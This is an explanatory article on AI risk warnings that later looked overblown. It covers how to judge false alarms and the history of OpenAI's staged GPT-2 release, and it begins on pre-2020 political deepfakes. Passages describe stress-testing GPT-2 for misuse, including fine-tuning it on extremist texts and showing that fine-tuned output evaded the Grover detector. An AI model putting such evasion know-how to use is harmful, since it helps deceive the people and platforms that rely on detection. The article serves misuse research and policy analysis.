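# AI risk warnings that seemed overblown, and how the press and public responded

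## How to judge a warning that did not come true

Since 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, researchers and officials have issued prominent warnings about what AI might do. Several later drew mockery or quietly fell out of use because the harm did not appear when expected. The best-known cases begin in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing system that its developer, OpenAI, at first declined to publish in full. Later warnings concerned political deepfakes (video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not), then mass misinformation from chatbots and, in 2023, human extinction. In 2026 the warnings were about cyberattacks and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

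A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not occur in the period it covered. The term does not imply bad faith or bad judgment. Even good weather forecasters regularly raise false alarms, mostly for statistical reasons.

A generative model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large number of examples and can produce new material of the same sort, such as text, pictures or speech. A language model, the kind that chatbots run on, writes passages by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. If the developer publishes the weights, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot then withdraw them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still watch for misuse and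 cut people off, which is why arguments about a model's dangers so often become arguments about how to release it.

### Four verdicts

When the harm fails to arrive, the warning may have been wrong, early, averted or misdirected. The calendar alone cannot tell these apart.

A lack of reported harm shows that a warning was wrong only if the period it covered is over, somebody has looked where the harm would appear, and no countermeasure can explain its absence. Hansen and Tickner applied a similar test in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, to 88 health and environmental scares that critics had listed as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%, on a scale from climate research) that the suspected risk was absent. Only four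 cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real. In another third, the science remained unsettled, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

Four in 88 understates how often warnings are wrong, though, because Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation and set aside any scare on which no regulator acted. Their count therefore omits the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, even though large studies found no such link and the warning was plainly wrong.

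One of the four that passed is the American swine flu scare of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the influenza of 1918, and one died. On the evidence officials had, a major epidemic had followed every new strain. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population of 200 million, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and vaccination is very unlikely to be the reason, since about 160 million people went without it. The programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until the threat was clearer, but others thought distribution would then take too long. They disagreed about how to respond, and one can side with the adviser without thinking the original alarm foolish.

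"Early" is the verdict most easily abused. A warning was early only if the same harm arrived later than predicted, by the mechanism the warner described. Suppose someone warns that forged letters will empty bank accounts within a year. The warning was early if forged letters empty them in year three, but not if burglars do. Without the requirement about mechanism, no warning could ever be proved wrong, and a warning would tell people only that harm will come eventually. Even a warning that was early got the date wrong, which matters to anyone who paid for protection in the meantime.

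A warning is misdirected if it was right about a capability but wrong about the victims, users or kind of harm. For example, someone might warn that forged letters will be used for bank fraud, when they are instead used to break up marriages. Calling a warning misdirected requires documented cases of the other harm, on a scale roughly comparable to what the warner feared. Otherwise, any minor nuisance could be used to defend a grand prediction. A single warning often contains several predictions, and the verdicts on them can differ.

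The last possibility is that the harm was averted because people acted on the warning. Supporting this claim requires naming the measure that prevented the harm and comparing the outcome with places or times that lacked it. Without that comparison, any year without a disaster could be credited to the warning. But when a warning works, the disaster that would have proved it right never happens, and people who know little about the preventive work may conclude that there was never any danger.

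### Y2K

People have argued over this point in the case of the "Y2K" or millennium bug for a quarter of a century. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, and in the 1990s many people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and firms spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came.

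Thomas, who had run Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that repairs prevented much more serious disruption, and gives specific examples of faults found beforehand. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. Some faults were missed. A pathology system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

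However, those who did little to prepare for Y2K suffered no serious trouble. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, that eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and that many small firms and schools everywhere made no preparations. No critical system failed during 1999 either, although the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur that year.

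*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged the country's spending of about $100 billion justified but called the low level of disruption elsewhere "somewhat surprising". It suggests that outsiders had known little about other countries' dependence on computers, that countries that started late had done a great deal in the last two months, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that contingency plans such as switching to manual operation had worked better than expected. The most frightening scenarios had depended on failures of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. The report says that tests in late 1999 implied that 0.001% of these chips would fail, compared with earlier projections of 2–3%.

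The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that unprepared countries such as South Korea and Russia benefited from other countries' work, because software makers sent their patches round the world. Quiggin had already replied to a similar argument. If safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, work done abroad could not have protected a country that hadn't checked its own, and if it could, Australia should have waited like Italy and saved much of its reported A$12 billion. Another explanation is that the unprepared countries were less computerised, which Quiggin calls absurd for Italy. On the standard account, the worst trouble should in any case have come where the machines were oldest.

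Italy is a poor control group, however, because it also spent a good deal. Thomas cites estimates of spending in 1999 that come to about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The record of failures is also incomplete. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem observed that 32 countries listed no incidents with the international monitoring centre, even though reliable news services had reported many there.

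The tests with clocks set forward are better evidence than any comparison of countries, because they show what the same machine did before anyone repaired it. They support the conclusion that repairs averted failures in critical systems at large organisations. The warning looks wrong for embedded chips and for the small businesses that mostly fixed faults as they arose. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepts roughly this division in answering programmers who had done the repairs, but complains that almost nobody seriously evaluated the costs and benefits. An evaluation by somebody else would have been useful, because Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999, Thomas had sold the remedy and the senators had pressed for it.

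### Whether the public heard the same warning

Before judging a warning, one should check what the warner actually said. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022), a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and complain that he said there was a wolf. People misunderstand the size of a threat as easily as its probability. In *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a shepherd reports a wolf as small as a chihuahua to villagers who understand "wolf" to mean a beast that will eat them all.

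Whether the press exaggerated a warning is therefore a separate question from the four verdicts. A reader can answer it by comparing the probability, date and any conditions in the headlines with those in the original statement. Even if the press did exaggerate, the warner may share the blame. Thomas concedes that suppliers and headline seekers exaggerated the Y2K threat, and adds that some of the exaggeration was "a necessary step" to get people to act.

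### When an unlikely danger is worth a warning

Even if everyone heard the 5%, we still have to ask whether the warning was worth giving. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it comes and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of raising and answering the alarm. A warning is worth giving when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to the fable. An alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, and it could save three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

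Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, considers a more lopsided case in an essay in her newsletter, worldspiritsockpuppet. If the loss is 100 times the cost of an alarm, a warning is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. At exactly 1%, a hundred alarms cost 100*C* and prevent, on average, one loss of 100*C*, so 99 false alarms for each real wolf break even. (This assumes that answering the alarm saves the whole flock. If it saves half, the threshold doubles to 2% and the break-even point falls to 49 false alarms.) Grace objects to treating a single warning that did not come true as a disgrace, because she thinks this frightens people who see real risks into keeping quiet. She was prompted partly by the charge that AI safety advocates had already cried wolf.

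A reader replied that the shepherd and the neighbours have different stakes. For the shepherd, a missed wolf may be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. For the neighbours, who have to get out of bed, it may be only about 10 times as bad, so responding is worthwhile for them only up to nine false alarms per wolf. If the chance of a wolf is between 1% and 10%, the shepherd is right to call and the neighbours are right to stay in bed. By the twentieth false alarm they have stopped coming, and nobody answers the twenty-first alarm even if there is a wolf. This is a good objection. It applies even if everyone acts sensibly, as long as an alarm inconveniences the listeners more than the person raising it, or they have less to lose from the danger.

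Roulston and Smith modelled how a forecaster might deal with listeners who lose patience with false alarms. The share of people who respond rises with the threshold *t* at which the forecaster issues warnings, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In the simplest version, that share equals *t*, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and responding costs next to nothing. The benefit, which is the share who respond multiplied by the losses that the warnings cover, is then proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²). It peaks at *t* = 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability. With more tolerant listeners and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold can still be about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half.

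So a forecaster with impatient listeners has a reason not to report a 20% chance of disaster. Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters published the probability and let each listener apply their own ratio, which also deals with the shepherd and the neighbours. They admit that the effect of false alarms on real people's compliance is poorly understood. However, Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that response does not usually fall after a single false alarm if people understand why it was false.

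### How much credit a warner should lose

Listeners should still learn something when several warnings in a row come to nothing. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be the better kind, whose warnings come true 10% of the time, or the worse kind, whose warnings come true 1% of the time. Five separate warnings then come to nothing, and nobody did anything to prevent the harm. The chance of that run is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 for the better kind and 0.99⁵ = 0.951 for the worse kind. Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how well it predicted what happened, puts the chance that the warner is the better kind at 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.951), or about 38%.

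Five misses in a row lower the listener's confidence that this is the better warner only from 50% to 38%. The chance that the sixth warning is real falls from 5.5% to about 4.4%, so anyone whose threshold for responding is 1% should still respond. It would take about 23 straight misses to lower the listener's confidence to 10%. One hit multiplies the odds that this is the better warner by ten, which offsets roughly two dozen misses.

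A listener can stop paying attention much sooner to a warner who claims 90% each time. If those figures were accurate, five misses in a row would have a one-in-100,000 chance of happening. The same five misses may be almost no evidence against one person and nearly conclusive against another, which is why denouncing or excusing a single failed warning settles so little. As Roulston and Smith remark, nobody can evaluate one probability forecast on its own.

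Grace's remedy is to collect many predictions from the same person or movement and score them. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A lower score is better. If ten of a hundred warnings come true, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09 and is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. A forecaster who said 90% each time scores 0.73. One who said 1% each time scores 0.098, slightly worse than the one who said 10%. Judging only one of the ninety warnings that did not come true would have made the forecaster who said 1% look wiser than the one who said 10%.

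Scoring a warning requires a probability, a date and a description of the harm clear enough for strangers to agree on whether it happened. Warners have an incentive to leave these out because nobody can refute a vague prediction, so listeners should give vague predictions little weight. Stating a probability may also help keep people responsive after false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that, in a laboratory game, flat recommendations were more prone than stated probabilities to the cry-wolf effect, the loss of response caused by earlier false alarms. A warning meant to prompt action needs two probabilities, one for the harm if nobody acts and one for the harm if people do, because otherwise a warner who succeeds in preventing a disaster gets the same score as one who warned of an imaginary one.

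## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 only listed things that malicious people might do with it, without giving a probability or a date. The San Francisco laboratory announced the language model on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and had learned from the text of 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. On other subjects it repeated itself, wandered off topic or described fires burning under water.

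AI researchers usually put a model's weights online with the paper that describes it. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper but released only a version of the model less than a tenth the size of the full one.

### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines made of it

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full model and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI warned that people could use such systems to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did these things by hand, and OpenAI worried that machines would make them much cheaper. The company also wrote that it was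 "not sure that it is the right decision today", acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

A day later, the *Independent* put it much more firmly in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI's announcements about GPT-2 in February, May, August and November 2019 do not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". Its policy director, Jack Clark, was also milder when he spoke to reporters that week. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quotes him as "not sounding the alarm" yet, though this might change after two or three more years of progress. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark estimated that the technology would be mature enough for people to use it for disinformation or propaganda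 in "one or two years". These remarks, both about what later systems would be able to do, are the closest thing to a dated prediction in the episode.

The headline "too dangerous to release" was still a rough but recognisable paraphrase of OpenAI's decision not to publish a model because people might misuse it, but it left out the company's doubt. The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not know this model to be dangerous but was not completely sure that it wasn't, and that its concern was with text generators in general. The same article puts much of the blame on OpenAI, which had sent selected journalists an embargoed email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models. Journalists understandably conflated the two. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the resulting headline "overwrought".

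The phrase "too dangerous to release" has outlasted GPT-2 itself. *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026) reposted a 2019 *Slate* article to a discussion forum in April 2026, and a commenter there put GPT-2 first in a list of OpenAI's overhyped moments. Critics of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have also used GPT-2 as a comparison. Two of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement, Clark and Dario Amodei, are now at Anthropic, but the announcement gives no ground for attributing the phrase to any of the signatories.

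### Why OpenAI held it back

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff. One senior staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues advising against a release before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and sent them to colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

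Cameron admitted to a symbolic motive as well. The staff expected AI to improve quickly and thought researchers would need practice in withholding their work before it mattered, even if the first attempt looked like a joke. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before its competitors did. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed generating "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system.

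The people recalling these events have a reputation to defend, but their accounts are not especially flattering, which makes them easier to believe. The accounts suggest that the fear was real and that OpenAI also wanted people to notice.

### Four releases and a watch on the forums

In May OpenAI announced that it would publish GPT-2 in steps, which it called staged release. Each step would release a larger version and give people time to see what others did with it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the results when the last step came in November.

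| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First edition of the report, template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Better detector, updated report |

(OpenAI at first counted the two smallest versions as 117 million and 345 million.)

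To help the company judge whether a release was safe, Solaiman and colleagues sorted malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill or money, who may be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for flooding websites with spam. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a computer security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as teams working for a state.

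OpenAI's staff then watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They looked for signs, such as shared code or instructions, that people were moving from discussing misuse to working on it. They found people discussing possible misuses, including spam and phishing, but few explicit plans and no malicious code, and those people showed little understanding of the technology. The discussion had already declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably prompted much of the interest the company then detected.

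Watching forums works for the two lower tiers because people in them recruit, boast and ask for help in public. A government department has its own programmers and no reason to post its plans there. It could also train a similar model itself, leaving OpenAI no download to notice. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that their monitoring did not rule out misuse by states, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting the top tier. They also considered that tier the most likely to have both the means and the motive.

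In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which was a reasonable ground for taking the next step in the release. The finding was also limited, because the public had only had the smaller versions. It could not show what people would do with the full model, which only OpenAI and its research partners had been able to download.

### Could it fool people?

Two of those partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first asked people to judge news stories that a person had selected from the model's better output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles.

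Picking stories by hand makes a model's output look better, and it takes labour that a mass disinformation campaign would want to save. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study with no human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read one story each. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

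The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first gap was statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. Readers often noticed mistakes but excused them because the story sounded plausible. One objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news" in their written comments, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the stories.

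These numbers are useful for little beyond comparing the models with one another. Everyone in the second study read a generated story, so there is no score for real journalism to compare with 6.91. Kreps and McCain also tested the versions one after another instead of randomly assigning readers to them, so some of the difference could come from differences between the groups of readers.

OpenAI took the small final gap as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is weaker than it looks because it compared the full model with a version already public. The larger jump in credibility came with the version OpenAI had released in August, two months before Kreps and McCain reported these scores. If a developer compares each release only with the last one, the small increases in risk can add up to a large one without anyone having decided to accept it.

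The other partner was a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California that studies terrorism and extremism. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie wanted to know whether extremists could get GPT-2 to produce propaganda by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of texts). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four collections: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works including Mao's *Little Red Book*. They then prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, and joined four answers into one text. They made about 50 such texts per copy.

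Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic separated the ideologies fairly cleanly. But the white supremacist copy at one point produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had described anti-Christian arguments to refute them. The study shows that someone with suitable texts could get GPT-2 to produce passages that sound like a given movement. However, Newhouse and colleagues measured word choice and had not yet tested whether the passages would convince or recruit anyone.

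### Could anyone catch it?

If software can reliably recognise machine-written text, platforms can filter it, which reduces the danger. OpenAI's simple detector from May compared word frequencies. On text generated without restrictions on word choice, it was 74% accurate for the full model and 88% accurate for the smallest version. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had adapted RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, into a detector that was right about 95% of the time.

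OpenAI measured the detector's 95% accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but when machine text is rare, most of the posts it flags would be human. If 100 posts in 10,000 come from a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 human posts, so about 84% of its flags are false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one flag in eleven would be false. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and it did not consider 95% enough for a detector to be used alone.

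Fine-tuning made GPT-2's output harder to detect. The Middlebury team tested Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington that could both generate fake news and detect machine-written text. Grover missed most of the text from the team's extremist versions of GPT-2, but it almost never labelled human writing as machine-written. If it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason to look closer. Detection was therefore more promising for exposing campaigns than for filtering individual posts.

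### The quarrel over publishing

Many AI researchers disliked the February decision from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that anyone could train an equivalent model in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight processors instead would cost around $20,000, and training would take ten months. At those prices, withholding the model would stop students and small firms but not a foreign power trying to swing an election, which Howard considered the most likely abuser.

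Howard still saw merit in a pause of a couple of months. In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to prepare, and Howard did not want AI researchers to make a habit of creating similar surprises. Asked to choose, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." Releasing the model would bring malicious use forward, but withholding it would leave fewer people able to build defences.

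The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, attacked the comparison with computer security implied by OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. No comparable fix existed for people's readiness to believe what they read, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF also complained that journalists had tried the full model before independent academics could, and that OpenAI had listed dangers without seriously assessing them. These were good criticisms, and they improved the later stages of the release. From May onwards, OpenAI addressed some of them by setting out a plan for staged release and sharing the model with outside researchers.

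Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI*, in the online AI magazine The Gradient, disagreed more sharply and appealed to the company to publish. It distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. Governments have to restrict uranium because knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, whereas knowing about Photoshop does protect people from doctored photographs. Zhang thought machine-written text would likewise lose its power to deceive once everybody had heard of it, and would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

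Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that text is different because people rely on it for nearly everything they tell one another. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. During an American dispute over internet regulation, investigators had spotted fake public comments because the comments followed almost the same template. A language model could make every comment different, and a comment only has to be a sentence or two long, so GPT-2's tendency to drift off topic in longer text would hardly matter.

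The Cornell results do little to support Zhang. After eight months of publicity about a machine that wrote fake news, none of the 600 readers mentioned in their comments that a machine might have written the text. Kreps and McCain did not ask them directly, and awareness may need longer than eight months to develop, but readers evidently did not yet consider the possibility automatically.

Others suspected a publicity stunt. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that OpenAI had invited the media in and "intentionally blew it up". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Critics also complained, on more technical grounds, that GPT-2 was nothing special. On one standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, it scored 17.5 against the previous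 record of 18.3 (lower is better), and one critic joked that the 0.8-point improvement must be what made it dangerous. Another test, which requires a model to keep track of a long passage, was more relevant to a machine that might write fake articles. Zelikman pointed out that the score on that test had fallen from 99 to 8.6.

Shevlane explains why a laboratory that withholds a model has trouble escaping the charge of hype. It has to argue that the model can do something new, since there's no point in withholding what everyone already has. That argument is also a claim to scientific credit, and university researchers already thought that company laboratories took too much credit. The interviews are evidence against the idea that OpenAI invented the danger to get attention. OpenAI may still have staged the announcement for maximum effect, and Cameron came close to admitting that it did.

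### How quickly others caught up

The critics who predicted easy replication were right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. That month the Brown University researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a similar model, partly to show how feasible replication was.

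Several people and groups who could have published comparable models chose not to. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and announced that he would release it, then decided against it after talking to other researchers. *Addendum*, his own evaluation, found that the copy performed significantly worse than OpenAI's original despite matching its design. The makers of Grover and the software company Hugging Face also held back their larger models. But staged release depended on everyone holding back, and two recent students ended it by publishing theirs.

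Opinion in August was divided much as it had been in February. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the engineer Chip Huyen said the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to do much good, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but "question[ed] whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 mostly hampered defenders, because the best tool for detecting a model's writing was the model itself.

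Cohen's point was widely held, but OpenAI's own tests are evidence against it, because they showed that defenders could do a good deal without the weights. RoBERTa, which is built differently from GPT-2, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. The detector needed a large supply of GPT-2's writing to learn from, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May.

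### What people did with the next model

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a more powerful successor, over the internet. Customers sent in text and got text back. Because the weights stayed on its own computers, the company no longer had to read forums for hints of misuse. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy public interface letting unskilled people produce synthetic text at scale would be a "substantial threat." OpenAI had now built something close to that, although it could cut off users' access.

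OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of actors it stopped were attempting a much wider range of misuse, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies. Expecting long fake articles, it had also limited how much text a customer could generate at once, but a pilot study showed that the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules. By 2022 OpenAI thought short posts that boosted misleading material might be the greater risk, which is close to what Zelikman had argued in The Gradient three years earlier.

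The contrast between feared and observed misuse is easy to overstate. OpenAI's February 2019 list of possible misuses included both spam and abusive content, but the headlines and OpenAI's own emphasis made fake news the main concern. The review also covers only the customers OpenAI caught and doesn't break down their aims. A competent propaganda agency might have hidden its purpose or used a model that nobody was monitoring.

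### Wrong, early, averted or misdirected

If the warning was that publishing GPT-2 would soon lead to large-scale deception, the evidence from 2019 is against it. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that less skilled actors were not as immediate a threat as OpenAI had thought. There is a good case that this part of the warning was wrong, but it rests on monitoring that could not detect state actors and that, as far as the published record shows, ended the day the full model was released.

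OpenAI could argue that it averted the harm by withholding the full model for nine months, but a similar model was available from August, so the real delay was closer to six months, and anyone with $100,000 and some expertise could get around it. If the staged release had been preventing a large rise in abuse, that rise should have come after the full release in November 2019. The company's 2022 review does not mention such a rise, though this is only weak evidence because the review was about GPT-3. The delay did give researchers time to build detectors and study readers, which was useful preparation, but nobody has shown that this work stopped any particular harm.

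The term "misdirected" partly fits the warning. People used OpenAI's next model for medical spam more than its staff had expected, but a few hundred offenders among its customers fell far short of the mass disinformation that OpenAI had in mind.

The strongest case is that the warning was early, at least about the capability. Clark has since made that case in a retrospective essay. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes its comparison with financial traders, who may be right about what will happen and still go broke because they were wrong about when. By 2024, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, about one five-thousandth of Howard's estimate, and much larger models were free to download. The policy lesson Clark drew, in a passage that *GPT2 five years on* reproduces, was to prefer a few measures that would be good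 in any future to a confident bet on one forecast.

OpenAI's warning, however, was that people could use cheap, convincing text to deceive others on a large scale. Judging whether they did requires evidence from the chatbots that followed.

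## Political deepfakes before the 2020 US election

In 2019, OpenAI worried about machine-written text, but most public alarm about AI forgery concerned video. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in November 2017, opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic films. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but the software kept spreading, and people soon asked what would happen if someone used it on a political candidate.

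### How the fear grew

In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump with an obscenity. The screen then splits to show the actor and director Jordan Peele, who is supplying the voice and tells viewers to be more careful about what they trust online. Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018) reported an audience of more than 4.8 million by September. Despite that title, making the clip required a video effects professional and took 56 hours, according to The New Daily (2018).

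That July, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) set out in *Deep Fakes* the harms they expected, from ruined private lives to manipulated elections and damaged national security. They also described a less obvious danger they named the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage grows as the public learns that convincing fakes exist.

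At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), held on 13 June, the chairman, Adam Schiff, asked his colleagues to imagine a hostile state forging a video of a candidate accepting a bribe. He said social media companies had to write their policies immediately, not in 2021, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". According to CNN (2019), he had said earlier that month that a Russian deepfake of a candidate might be the "most severe escalation" the country could face. Schiff gave no probability, and much of what he said was about what deepfakes could do, but he tied his warning to the 2020 elections, whereas OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had no date.

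Headlines had fewer caveats. Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019) quoted several of these headlines, including "Deepfakes Are Coming. We Can No Longer Believe What We See", from a *New York Times* opinion article.

Legislators and platforms responded before the election. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result. California followed in October with two measures, Tech Times (2019) reported. One targeted political deepfakes in the 60 days before a vote, and the other let people sue over pornographic deepfakes. Facebook and Twitter added rules on deepfakes early in 2020.

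### Why forgers did not bother

Some writers doubted the threat early on. A 2018 essay in Undark predicted that deepfakes would not figure significantly in the 2020 elections, and urged people to study why false stories spread instead of how forgers make them.

Russell Brandom made the fuller case in *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem*, published in The Verge in 2019, before the hearing. Propagandists had been active during the year the software was available, but Brandom pointed out that none of the tens of thousands of fake accounts that Facebook and Twitter had unmasked had produced a deepfake video. He suggested two reasons. First, programs could detect the traces that deepfake software left, and Facebook had been filtering for doctored video since the previous September, so a deepfake was more likely to attract attention than an ordinary edit or a plain lie. Second, propaganda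 rarely depends on good evidence. The false report that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, for example, was a short article on an obscure website, and it spread because people wanted to believe it.

Brandom called the panic a "false alarm", though he allowed that a wave of political deepfakes could prove him wrong the next day. His weakest claim was that anyone could already use the technology and that it wasn't useful. That same year, the detection company Deeptrace found that many deepfake programs still required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. If this difficulty was deterring forgers, they might make more political deepfakes once the tools became easier to use.

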